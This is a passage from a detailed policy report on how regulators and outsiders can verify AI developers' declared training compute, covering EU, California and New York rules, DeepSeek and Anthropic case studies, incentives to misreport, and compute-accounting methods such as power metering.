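Developers may estimate the total in either of two ways. The architecture-based method multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass, and for many language models the six-operation rule is close enough. The hardware-based method uses

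C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U the average utilisation. Operations count equally under both methods, whatever the number format.

One of the annex's examples is an image model whose developer reported 200,000 hours on A100 chips. With a peak of 300 trillion operations per second and 50 per cent utilisation, the calculation is

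200,000 × 3,600 × (3 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10^23 operations,

which the annex rounds to 10^23. The chip-hours come from the developer, but the 50 per cent is an assumption. The annex makes the same assumption for a language model trained on H100s.

If we assume 50 per cent utilisation for Llama 3.1 405B, the chip-hours on Meta's model card give 5.5 × 10^25 operations, 45 per cent more than the six-operation rule gives. The 38 to 43 per cent utilisation that Meta measured would give 4.2 to 4.7 × 10^25, or 10 to 24 per cent more than the rule. The guidelines also don't define utilisation, so a developer could use the "GPU utilisation" figure from NVIDIA's standard monitoring tool, which would badly overstate the total.

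A company may report an estimate if its best judgement is that the estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. The true value behind a report of 2.3 × 10^25 could therefore be anywhere from 1.6 to 3.0 × 10^25, so the second significant figure means little. The company must record its assumptions and the uncertainty they cause.

The margin has more effect just below the threshold. A company that estimates 8.0 × 10^24 has no duty to notify, even though its actual total could reach 1.04 × 10^25 and still be within the permitted error. Companies estimate before training, so some allowance is unavoidable, and the duty to keep monitoring should catch some of these cases later. But the Commission won't see the calculation unless it asks.

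### Penalties, and who can see the records

According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or, if its worldwide annual turnover exceeds €500 million, up to 3 per cent of that turnover. Grounds for a fine include failing to notify and supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", whether intentionally or negligently. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

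Article 91, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*, also lets the Commission demand the provider's required documentation and any additional information needed to assess compliance. That wording seems broad enough to cover chip-hour logs and stored counter readings.

A separate power to evaluate models gives deeper access to the model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to request source code, model weights and access to the machines that host the model. The Commission can ask for everything the company's own employees can reach, and can require the company to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing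 Act* (2026).

The regulation's list of possible types of access does not mention training logs or the cluster that trained the model, which may differ from the machines that host it. The list is open-ended, so the Commission could try to include both. An evaluator who has the weights can count the parameters, but the weights do not record how many tokens the developer used or how long the chips ran.

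In each case the company produces what the Commission asks for. The guidelines list the Commission's enforcement powers as requesting information, evaluating models, requiring measures and imposing fines. The list does not include searching a company's offices or data centres. If a company prepared false logs to match a false estimate, the Commission would therefore be reading the false logs, though supplying them would expose the company to a further fine.

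The Commission also needs a reason to check, which could come from an alert by its scientific panel or a complaint from a company that builds products on the model. Developers that have not signed the EU's voluntary code of practice may receive more requests, because the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them, will know less about how they comply.

The duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market, including a model used only inside the company if that use is essential to a product it sells. The notification duty might not cover a model that a developer keeps entirely for its own research, however much compute went into it.

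California's SB 53 has no equivalent of the European notification. A developer that releases a frontier model must publish a transparency report with details including the model's intended uses. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days.

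The statute, as enacted, forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also forbids large developers from making such statements about how they follow their safety frameworks. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. The statute does not clearly cover a false operation count, but a developer that hid a model above 10^26 operations would probably break the law by failing to publish the documents required for it. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the unredacted information for five years, but it does not have to keep training logs.

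SB 53 gives no agency a special power to inspect compute records, although the Attorney General has general powers to demand documents in an investigation. The verification that Ziosi and co-authors describe in their Carnegie report concerns claims about risks and about how well safety practices work. An official checking those claims would usually assume that the developer had correctly identified which models the law covers.

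New York's RAISE Act follows the same model and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said that large developers would have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and that the state's Attorney General could sue over missing reports or false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law also creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services to assess these companies, but its central disclosures, like California's, concern safety practices and incidents rather than operations.

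### What a public check can do: DeepSeek-V3

An outsider with no legal powers can still test a declaration if the developer publishes enough numbers. The Chinese company DeepSeek published enough in its December 2024 technical report on the language model DeepSeek-V3. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek reported that pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for China, with slower links between chips.

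The six-operation rule gives

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

Dividing by the chip-hours gives the average speed of each chip:

(3.3 × 10^24) ÷ (2.664 × 10^6 × 3,600 s) ≈ 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second.

This is about 340 trillion operations per second, or 35 per cent of the chip's peak with 16-bit numbers and 17 per cent with 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek did much of the work in 8 bits, so the true percentage lies between the two. Meta's chips reached about 400 trillion in 16 bits. DeepSeek's speed is therefore plausible for a sparse model on chips with slow links.

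The check could have shown that the declared chip-hours were too low. Even at the chips' 8-bit peak, 3.3 × 10^24 operations would take at least 460,000 chip-hours, so a claim of 300,000 would have been impossible. A claim of 600,000 would have implied that the chips ran at 77 per cent of that peak, possible on paper but very hard to believe for a run of this kind. When DeepSeek's low training cost drew attention in early 2025, this calculation gave sceptics some reason to accept the chip-hours for the final run.

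Other figures in the report are consistent with each other. It gives 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, which comes to 2.664 million chip-hours for the whole run, or 54 days on DeepSeek's 2,048 chips. But DeepSeek supplied all of these numbers, so their agreement shows mainly that its arithmetic is correct.

A developer could pass this check with false figures if it misreported tokens and chip-hours by the same factor. If it had really used twice as many of each as it reported, the calculated speed would still be 340 trillion operations per second. Outsiders can confirm one input, the parameter count, because DeepSeek released the weights, but they can't count the tokens or chip-hours in the same way.

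The chip-hours alone set a loose upper limit. At the 8-bit peak, 2.664 million hours would allow 1.9 × 10^25 operations, nearly six times the figure from the rule and above the EU's threshold of 10^25. The chips could not have sustained that speed, so DeepSeek-V3 was almost certainly below the threshold if the reported hours are right.

The calculation also omits any compute that DeepSeek did not count in those hours. DeepSeek used another 124,000 chip-hours, less than 5 per cent more, to extend the model's context and post-train it. The report excludes earlier research and experiments from its cost figures and gives no number for them. The EU would not require DeepSeek to count most of that research, but it would require it to count the compute used to generate private synthetic data. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 partly on examples generated by another of its models, and did not say how much compute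 that took.

### How little companies publish

Few developers disclose as much as DeepSeek. In *AI leaders say they want transparency*, an article for Our World in Data, Bachler, Ritchie and Ortiz-Ospina (2026) chart the training compute of notable AI models since 1950. Most of the data points are indirect estimates by Epoch AI, which can be wrong by a factor of 30 or more. In a shorter version, *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) puts the possible error at up to a factor of 30 and adds that half of the models are missing because researchers could not estimate their compute.

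Information is scarcest for the leading models, where a regulator would most want it. Ritchie's timeline of these models has no figures from companies, and it lacks even a rough estimate for nearly every model of the past year. An estimate that could be off by a factor of 30 is also nearly useless for applying a threshold. A model estimated at 10^26 operations could have used 3 × 10^24, well below the EU's limit, or 3 × 10^27.

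Estimates are better when a company publishes a model's size and training data, as Meta did, with errors closer to tens of per cent. Errors are largest when a company publishes neither and researchers have to work backwards from prices, speed and test scores. Coverage was already incomplete in 2023, when Epoch AI had compute figures for 44 of 70 notable base models, according to its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

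These estimates are also used to forecast how many models a law will cover. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one. The scenarios differ in their assumptions about investment and the number of models. If the estimates for existing frontier models are systematically too high, a projection based on them will probably be too high.

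Ritchie and colleagues want companies to publish the number for every model, and point out that they could do it immediately, since they already track it. They want to find out how much of AI's progress comes from more compute and how much from better methods. Kevin Lacker, a reader, replied under Ritchie's post that companies would count FLOP in different ways. That is a good reason to publish the method along with the number, but hardly a reason to withhold both, because a figure uncertain by a third is far better than one uncertain by a factor of 30. The EU requires companies to report both privately.

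### Anthropic's statement of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, three days before that article appeared, Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year were under 10^26 operations, and that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. This gave outsiders an unusual chance to compare their estimates with a company's own account, but Anthropic gave no figures for individual models and did not explain how it had counted.

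Anthropic published a curve of its models' pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. OpenAI had published a similar curve the month before. The curve can't confirm the compute figure, because a model can reach a lower loss through more training or through better methods, and Anthropic argued that better methods accounted for most of the improvement.

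One of the outside estimators explained what the statement did to his numbers. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the post by backslashN, had guessed that the Opus 4 series of Claude models took about 3 × 10^26 operations to pre-train. He had assumed a sparse model with 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each of them. After the statement he moved to about 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each. The six-operation rule shows the effect:

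6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (120 × 6.5 × 10^11) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26

6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (60 × 4.5 × 10^11) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25.

Nesov derived the number of tokens from the number of parameters, so an error in the parameters affects the result twice. Cutting the parameters by 31 per cent roughly halves the total, and halving the tokens per parameter halves it again. He had inferred the model's size partly from what it probably cost Anthropic to serve customers, which depends on how efficiently the chips run. He now suspects he assumed too high an efficiency and the wrong number format for training.

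If Anthropic's statement applies to those models, as he thinks it probably does, his first guess was off by a factor of at least three. That is a modest error for this field, but it moves the models across California's threshold. A regulator can use an outside estimate of this quality to decide which companies to ask about, but not to establish that a particular model is covered.

Nesov changed his assumptions to fit Anthropic's statement, so his revised estimate is not evidence that the statement is true. Other combinations of size, data and efficiency would have fitted equally well, and if the statement were wrong, his new numbers would be wrong too. Correcting estimates in this way makes them more accurate when the company is honest, but outsiders can then no longer use them to check its statements independently.

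The wording of the statement also makes it hard to test. "Most" of a year's models could include many small ones, so showing that one model used more than 10^26 would not disprove the claim. Nesov thinks that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, did use more than that. DeepSeek's declaration was easier to test because it gave numbers for a single named model.

What Anthropic chose to count could also affect the figure. It includes post-training, as backslashN noted, but it is unclear whether it includes the generation of synthetic data, or the original training of a model that Anthropic later updated and released under a new name. The EU would generally require developers to count both. Nesov believes that such continued training is common at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic separately publishes figures on how it divides its computing among different uses, but these do not give a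 total for any one model.

None of this suggests the statement is false. Anthropic knows its own compute, while outsiders were guessing at nearly every input, so Anthropic's account is probably closer to the truth. The Commission can check it more easily than the public can. A model just under California's threshold is at nearly ten times the EU's, so if Anthropic offers it in Europe, the Commission should have an estimate to two significant figures and a description of the method. The Commission must protect confidential information, so the public may never learn whether the two accounts agree.

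## Incentives to misreport, and the forms misreporting takes

When outsiders can't confirm a figure, how far they should believe it depends partly on what the developer would gain from a false one and what it would lose if someone found out. In the economics of law enforcement, a lie pays when

B > p × F,

where B is the benefit of the lie, p is the chance of detection and F is the liar's total loss if caught. To deter the lie, p has to be at least B ÷ F.

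In a hypothetical case, a developer saves $20 million by avoiding a legal duty and loses $1 million if caught. No detection rate would deter it, because it would come out $19 million ahead even if it were certain to be caught. If the loss were $200 million, a detection rate of 10 per cent would be enough.

California can seek at most $1 million for a single violation, so most of the deterrence may have to come from other losses. Investors who relied on a false disclosure can sue. Customers and governments may stop trusting the developer's other statements, including those about safety. Losing access to a market as large as the EU's could cost a big company far more than a fine.

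Whistleblowers raise p instead. If 50 employees know about a lie and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 per cent. Three people may be enough to change one total in a report, and if only they know, the chance is about 3 per cent.

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish compute disclosures through a channel that carries penalties for misreporting. They would start with the safety framework that SB 53 requires and move as soon as possible to financial disclosures or another channel with real liability. They expect a chief executive and board facing that liability to check their own company's figures more carefully. Liability would not stop every executive from lying, or staff from conspiring without the leadership's knowledge. They also warn that a company can drift into misleading figures without anyone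 lying outright, for example by classifying work on capabilities as something else.

### When honesty is the cheaper choice

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) models when people will report their own harmful acts. Someone who has committed such an act can admit it and pay a guaranteed charge r, or stay silent and risk a larger sanction s with probability p. They report if r ≤ p × s. An authority that sets r equal to p × s deters as many people as it would without self-reporting, but saves money because it needn't investigate those who confess.

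Training a large model is lawful, so what an honest report costs a developer is the expense of meeting the duties that follow. Reporting honestly is cheaper when that expense is less than the expected fine for misreporting, p × F. A legislature can therefore encourage honest counts by keeping the duties at the threshold light, as well as by raising fines or auditing more. This favours Heim and Koessler's idea of a threshold that triggers only notification and closer study. A ban above a threshold encourages misreporting, because a developer who reports honestly must either give up the model or admit a violation.

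When several acts carry different charges, Kaplow and Shavell's best scheme has the largest possible penalty for lying, none for telling the truth, and more audits for people who report less. The audit probability for a report with charge r is

(highest charge − r) ÷ (maximum sanction − r).

As an invented example, suppose the duties cost $5 million above 10^25 operations and $20 million above 10^26, and a developer that lies can lose at most $100 million. The regulator would audit 20 per cent of developers that report being below both thresholds, about 16 per cent of those that report being between them, and none that report being above the higher one. It would audit most heavily the companies that say they have crossed no threshold, and under the EU's system those companies send the European Commission nothing. The regulator could keep this group small by leaving out companies with too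 few chips to have reached either threshold.

Imperfect audits make false declarations harder to deter. If an audit misses 40 per cent of false declarations, auditing 20 per cent of developers gives a detection rate of only 12 per cent. For complying with a $20 million duty to be cheaper than evading it, the loss a developer faces if caught must then rise from $100 million to about $167 million. Auditors can also wrongly accuse honest developers. Kaplow and Shavell note that in their model everyone punished for a false report is innocent, because all the guilty have confessed. Regulators of compute should take that risk seriously, since honest counts of the same run can differ by a third or more.

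A regulator may also be unable to afford the audits it needs. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) studies how to combine audits and penalties when agents may misreport, including when the authority has a fixed audit budget. If a regulator can audit only two of 40 developers a year, chosen at random, each has a 5 per cent chance of being audited. Even if audits caught every misreport, the loss from being caught would have to be at least 20 times the cost of complying to deter misreporting.

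Kaplow and Shavell give three reasons why people don't always report truthfully. The discount for honesty may be too small. Some people underestimate the risk or don't know that they have done anything reportable. Others know that detection is unlikely in their own circumstances. A developer that trains in its own data centre may know this, and one that has not tracked its synthetic data may not know its total.

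The theory also applies to corrections. If a false declaration carries a $50 million penalty when detected, and the chance of detection is 20 per cent, a developer will voluntarily correct an old figure only if doing so costs no more than $10 million. The penalty for a voluntary correction therefore has to be at least 80 per cent lower than the penalty for being caught, and lower still if detection is less likely.

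### How the incentives differ

A start-up near a threshold may have a strong reason to stay below it. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued in November 2026 that a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs could burden smaller developers and favor better-funded laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. A start-up also has less to lose from a fine, because it can't pay more than it owns.

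A developer planning a run just above the threshold can lawfully avoid the duties by training a slightly smaller model. Cutting the run from 1.2 × 10^25 to 9.9 × 10^24 operations would raise the model's prediction error by about 3 per cent, on the scaling relation used in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025). Lying would therefore gain the developer only the value of avoiding that increase in error, which may be much less than the cost of complying with the duties. A developer whose run is far above the threshold gains more by lying, but must also understate its compute by more.

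A leading laboratory usually has at least one model above the threshold already, so it may gain little by understating another. It also has more revenue and reputation at stake. The incentive to misreport could grow if laboratories agreed to limit their training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that each laboratory adopt limits based on pre-training loss and other measures, and not cross them until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan wants to work on shared measures but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Under any such limit, a laboratory could gain months of lead over competitors by reporting a false figure, so the voluntary figures that companies publish now are a poor guide to how honest they would be under a binding limit. Anthropic expects its figures on compute allocation to shift if laboratories coordinate.

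A cloud tenant can't easily lie to its provider about chip-hours, because the provider bills for them. It can more easily misdescribe what the chips did, or divide the work among providers. Ansari cites a proposal by Egan and Heim that providers add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a regulatory threshold. This would work across providers only if they shared their totals. A tenant caught lying could lose its access to chips, but its provider would lose a customer by reporting it.

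For a state under a treaty, the gain from misreporting, B, could be a military or economic lead, and the penalty if caught, F, depends on what the other parties do. No court can fine the state, and if the other parties respond only by abandoning the treaty, a state that wanted to abandon it anyway loses little. A state can also lower the probability of detection, p, by punishing whistleblowers, and it can alter honest figures from its companies before passing them on.

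### Reasons to overstate, and to appear efficient

False figures can also be too high. A start-up seeking investment may exaggerate its training runs to look like a serious competitor, just as people connected fake GPUs to io.net to collect rewards. Some regulatory designs would also reward exaggeration. If a treaty required every party to halve its compute, a party that overstated its starting level would keep a larger allowance.

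A developer may also want a low figure for prestige, because building a good model cheaply suggests skill. The best-known example is DeepSeek's reported cost of about $6 million for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek calculated this by multiplying 2.79 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, object that DeepSeek produced V3 partly by distilling its more powerful model R1, and that the figure leaves out R1's training. Their objection shows that a narrow total is a poor guide to the cost of a whole project, but it does not show that DeepSeek lied, since the company said that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Many people who repeated the number left out that qualification.

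A developer may also need less compute because it relies on someone else's model. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts said this was not the only explanation for the companies' efficiency. If the accusation is true, the companies' own compute counts could still be accurate, because the American developers did the computation that trained the original models.

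If a developer gives investors a high compute figure and regulators a low one, someone can check the claims by comparing them.

### Five forms of misreporting

The table shows how different kinds of misreporting could affect one invented training run. The true total under the EU's rules is 1.1 × 10^25 operations: 7 × 10^24 for pre-training, 1.5 × 10^24 for generating private synthetic data and 2.5 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning. Generating attempts used 1.8 × 10^24 of the reinforcement learning operations.

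| Form | What the developer does | Total it reports |
|---|---|---|
| False figure | States a number it knows is wrong | Any number it likes |
| Favourable accounting | Assumes 40 per cent utilisation when the chips averaged 45 | 9.8 × 10^24 |
| Omitted stage | Leaves out the synthetic data | 9.5 × 10^24 |
| Training labelled as inference | Treats the attempts in reinforcement learning as ordinary use of the model | 9.2 × 10^24 |
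| One run presented as several | Calls the reinforcement learning a separate model | 8.5 × 10^24 and 2.5 × 10^24 |

All of these totals can fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, and only the first row requires an invented number. But the effects are modest. A developer that had used 10^26 operations would have to understate its total by more than 90% to get below the threshold, and small adjustments to utilisation or synthetic data could not do that.

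*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes two excuses. A developer could claim that it spread its compute over several models, or that it used much of the compute inefficiently and gained little from it. Either claim could be true. The paper adds that companies do not necessarily track the exact compute used in training, so some wrong figures will come from poor records.

The label "inference" is especially open to dispute because it can be accurate when the work runs and wrong later. If a developer serves a customer and then trains on the model's answer, the same operations have served both purposes. Dean and Larsen's proposed database would record whether each piece of inference feeds into training, and their example disclosure lists such work as a separate category, at 2 per cent of all compute.

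### Where interpretation ends

The utilisation row shows how hard it can be to tell lawful interpretation from misreporting. If the developer never measured utilisation, 40 per cent may be a reasonable assumption, and stating it openly in the report is lawful interpretation. If its engineers had measured 45 per cent and it used 40 to stay below the threshold, it has misreported, even though both reports use the same formula and chip-hours.

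To distinguish misreporting from a legitimate choice, it helps to know whether the rule left the choice open, whether the developer knew of a better figure, and whether it disclosed its choice. The EU's rules exempt the compute used to train a teacher model, so a developer may omit it. Leaving out the compute used to generate private synthetic data contradicts the Commission's annex, so doing so without disclosure is misreporting. The EU can fine a company for supplying misleading information even if the company was only negligent.

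*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses "avoision" for conduct between lawful avoidance and evasion. It sorts avoision by whether a company tries to stay outside the AI Act altogether, claim an exemption from some of its provisions, or avoid a category with closer scrutiny. Arguments about training compute mostly concern the last of these. A developer that divides its training into two models for sound engineering reasons is making an ordinary business decision. If it does so only to keep each model below the threshold, but discloses the connection, its conduct may be avoision. If it hides the connection from a regulator whose rules count both models, it has misreported.

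Public statements often leave out the information needed to interpret them. Willison (2025) recorded Anthropic's statement that its model Sonnet 3.7 would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $30 million would buy about 4 × 10^25 operations, so the two claims are consistent. But Willison's note doesn't specify which stages Anthropic counted.

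### Closing the legal gaps

Pistillo and Villalobos looked for ways a developer could build a more capable model without breaking the rules on compute or triggering them. They wrote while the American executive order was in force, and some of the gaps they found have since closed.

One was fine-tuning. A developer could train a model to just below a threshold and then keep training it under the name of fine-tuning, and the executive order did not say whether the later operations counted. Counting all fine-tuning seemed impractical to Pistillo and Villalobos, since it usually takes less than 1 per cent of pre-training compute and a single website listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. They proposed counting it once it exceeded 15 per cent of the original compute, in one instance or in total. The number comes from a scaling law. They judged that a 2 per cent fall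 in prediction error was the smallest they could distinguish from random variation, and such a fall requires

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the original compute, an increase of 14.4 per cent. The proposal would leave a small gap of its own, because a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations could add 14 per cent and pass 10^26 without counting the addition. California now counts all fine-tuning by the developer, which closes both gaps.

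Distillation is harder to deal with. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer that trains an "incognito" teacher model above the compute threshold, never releases it, and sells a student model below it. They suggest applying the duties to any student whose teacher was above the threshold, or lowering the threshold tenfold for models built by reusing others. The tenfold figure is at the high end of their evidence. In one comparison, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 per cent less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction. Several of their other examples show that a student was much smaller than its teacher, but not that it was equally capable.

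Pistillo and Villalobos would also lower the thresholds for expanded models, which developers make by adding untrained parameters to a trained model and continuing training. Expansion saved 20 to 76 per cent of compute in the studies they cite, and they would halve the thresholds for such models, or reduce them to a fifth as a precaution. They would also count unusually heavy use of compute when a model answers requests, because 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount can replace roughly a hundredfold increase in training compute. However, a developer may not know before release how heavily customers will use a model, and Pistillo and Villalobos accept that the extra cost of each answer may limit this route anyway. They acknowledge that most of these savings come from experiments that were not designed to measure them.

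All four proposals change what a truthful developer must count or when its duties begin, but none would expose a false number. Lower thresholds would also bring more developers close to a threshold, where a small misstatement is enough to escape a duty.

### Accounting that someone can audit

Casper and colleagues start from the count itself and propose seven principles for it:

- Count all the compute that the developer spends on a project, including repeated work, discarded branches and teacher models.
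- Leave out the compute behind open resources that already existed.
- Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society.
- Allow reasonable estimates.
- Require an itemised report that an auditor can check.
- Set separate thresholds for cost and compute.
- Update the thresholds and standards regularly.

The itemised report would describe each activity and its purpose, give its cost and compute with the calculations, and justify every estimate and exemption. To omit reinforcement learning, a developer could no longer just publish a single total. It would have to leave a visible gap in the report, relabel the work or write a false entry.

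The exclusions need safeguards. A developer could openly release a half-finished model and then exclude the compute used to train it, so Casper and colleagues suggest still counting anything the developer released within, for example, the previous six months. They also define a developer to include several companies in a formal partnership, which stops partners from dividing up one project. Safety work is harder to separate because training that makes a model more reliable can also make it more capable, so they would require the developer to show that an excluded activity had no such effect.

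A separate cost threshold helps because a developer can substitute money for compute, or the reverse. Generating data with a model takes a lot of compute but little money, and a developer can instead pay people to write the data, which costs a lot but takes no compute. Spending also leaves invoices and financial accounts, which auditors already know how to check.

The EU's final guidelines depart from these principles by exempting repeated work and the training of teacher models. Casper and colleagues had read the Commission's earlier draft as counting teacher models. Their broader count would be closer to the chip logs, so an auditor would have fewer legitimate differences to explain. But it would also give a wasteful developer a higher figure than an efficient one with an equally capable model. They acknowledge other drawbacks, including the burden on companies and the risk of sharing sensitive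 information with regulators.

| Remedy | Forms it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed counting rules | Favourable accounting, omitted stages | A developer can still supply false inputs |
| Cumulative totals and rules on teachers | One run presented as several | The regulator must learn of unreleased models |
| Records of whether inference feeds into training | Training labelled as inference | The developer writes the records |
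| Itemised, audited reports | All five to some degree | An auditor may see only what the company provides |
| Penalties and liability | False figures, deliberate omissions | They deter little if detection is unlikely |

Auditors have incentives too. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that California passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028. It also describes an inquiry by METR, an AI evaluation group, into a hack of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The inquiry used $400,000 in tokens, and OpenAI paid for the credits. An auditor that needs a company's money or computers to do its work is easier for that company to influence, though this doesn't mean METR's findings were biased.

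### Documented cases and conjecture

As of December 2026, no case of a developer misreporting a model's training compute has been publicly confirmed. The disputes over DeepSeek's costs and over Chinese companies' use of American models are about other matters.

Export controls may give companies a further motive to misreport, because a company that wanted to hide restricted chips might also have to misstate its chip-hours. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (2026) found numerical patterns in published model weights that match Blackwell, a generation of NVIDIA chips whose export to China the US restricts. The patterns appear in six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group had released since April 2026. They show what hardware created the weights, which supports but does not prove the inference that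 the same hardware trained the models. They do not show how many operations the training took, or that any of the companies declared a false number.

The lack of confirmed cases of misreporting is weak evidence that developers report honestly. EU enforcement is only a few months old, and few leading developers publish a figure that outsiders could test, so a false figure could have gone unnoticed. So far, though, any claim that a particular developer supplied one is a guess.

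## Checking a declaration from outside the machine

A verifier with access to the data centre could count the chips, calculate the most they could have computed, and subtract every declared use that it has confirmed. If the remainder is too small for a forbidden training run, the operator can't have carried one out on those chips, whatever their counters show. Researchers call this method compute accounting. It is meant to rule out covert compute, the operations that an operator ran but did not declare.

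### Capacity minus confirmed uses

Take a cluster of 10,000 H100s over 90 days, which makes 21.6 million chip-hours. At top speed on 16-bit numbers, the chips could execute

10,000 × (7.776 × 10^6 s) × (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 7.7 × 10^25 operations.

If the verifier confirms what the chips did for 95 per cent of those hours, the remaining 1.08 million hours are enough for 3.8 × 10^24 operations, or twice that with 8-bit numbers. Both figures are below the EU's threshold of 10^25, so the verifier can rule out a hidden run of that size. It could not rule one out if it had confirmed only 80 per cent. To enforce the draft treaty's limit of 10^23 operations on post-training, it would have to confirm about 99.9 per cent.

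It is hard to confirm how a chip spent an hour, because a chip that does declared work at 40 per cent of its top speed could also do other work in that hour. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to deal with this.

| Approach | Total to explain | What the declared work explains | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume efficient work | Chip-hours in use | Declared operations ÷ (peak speed × a high utilisation) | Honest but inefficient operators can't explain all their hours |
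| Estimate operations from sensors | Hardware operations | Declared operations, plus a small allowance for repeated work | Power is a poor guide to operations |
| Match physical patterns | Chip-hours in use | Chip-hours whose power or network pattern fits the declared work | An operator might finish the work faster while keeping its pattern |

Llama 3.1 405B shows the difficulty with assuming efficient work. If the verifier assumes 50 per cent utilisation, the declared 3.8 × 10^25 operations explain

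(3.8 × 10^25) ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 × 3,600 × 0.5) ≈ 21.3 million chip-hours,

but Meta's model card lists 30.84 million. The other 9.5 million hours would have room for 1.7 × 10^25 operations at the same utilisation, more than the EU's threshold. Most of this gap disappears if the verifier assumes the roughly 40 per cent that Meta reported. But then an operator that secretly reached 50 per cent could finish its declared work early and use the spare time for something else. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help honest operators become more efficient, so that a high assumption would not make them look guilty.

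### Why the inventory has to be complete

The subtraction covers only the chips on the verifier's list. If a state hid another 5,000 H100s and ran them at 40 per cent of top speed for a year, they would execute about 6.2 × 10^25 operations, and the figures for its declared chips would still add up. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the search for undeclared clusters as a separate task. They point out that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part, since a cheat will choose the route least likely to be detected.

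Scher and Thiergart would track the chips themselves and rely less on finding secret data centres. Few companies make advanced chips, so the supply chain is fairly easy to monitor, whereas secret data centres could become harder to find if better distributed training lets many small sites work as one. Inspectors would register chips at the factory and follow each transfer. In the data centre, they would check the chips' identifying numbers and install cameras to make sure nobody added or removed any. For chips already sold, the register might have to start from another declaration by the owners.

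The list must also give the right speed for each chip. A chip designer helping its own government to cheat could understate a chip's speed. To check the speed, Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the chip with known ones, or removing its layers one at a time and examining them under a microscope.

An operator could also split a violation between spare time on declared chips and a small hidden cluster, keeping each part below the limit. Baker and colleagues suggest halving the limit for each check, so a treaty limit of 10^26 operations would become 5 × 10^25 on declared chips and 5 × 10^25 on undeclared ones.

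### What a power meter can rule out

A meter that the verifier attaches to the power supply doesn't depend on the operator's chips or software. Every operation uses energy, so the total energy ought to limit how many operations ran. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham worked out how tight that limit is. They start from

P = r × F + P₀,

where P is the power a chip draws, F is the number of operations it executes per second, r is the energy each operation uses, and P₀ is overhead such as leakage and cooling.

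The verifier could subtract the overhead and divide by r only if r were constant, but r depends on the number format, the values the chip multiplies, where it stores them and its voltage. On an A100, r ranged from 0.79 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for multiplying 8-bit zeros to 19.5 for 32-bit numbers with the most demanding values, a 25-fold difference. The operator chooses all of these conditions and the meter measures only total power, so the same reading can come from a small number of high-energy operations or a large number of low-energy ones.

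An operator could use this to hide work. It would run its declared work as cheaply as possible and spend the energy it saved on covert operations. The verifier could not object as long as the total stayed within what honest work might have used. The most the operator could hide is therefore

covert operations ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × declared operations + overhead range] ÷ r_covert.

Here r_high and r_low are the most and least energy a declared operation might use, and r_covert is the least energy a covert operation might use. The overhead range is the highest plausible overhead energy for the period minus the lowest.

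The researchers define β as the largest amount of covert compute that the meter can't exclude, as a share of what the chip could have executed in the declared number format over the whole period. If the declared work uses a share h of that capacity, dividing the inequality by capacity turns its right-hand side into sh + b, where

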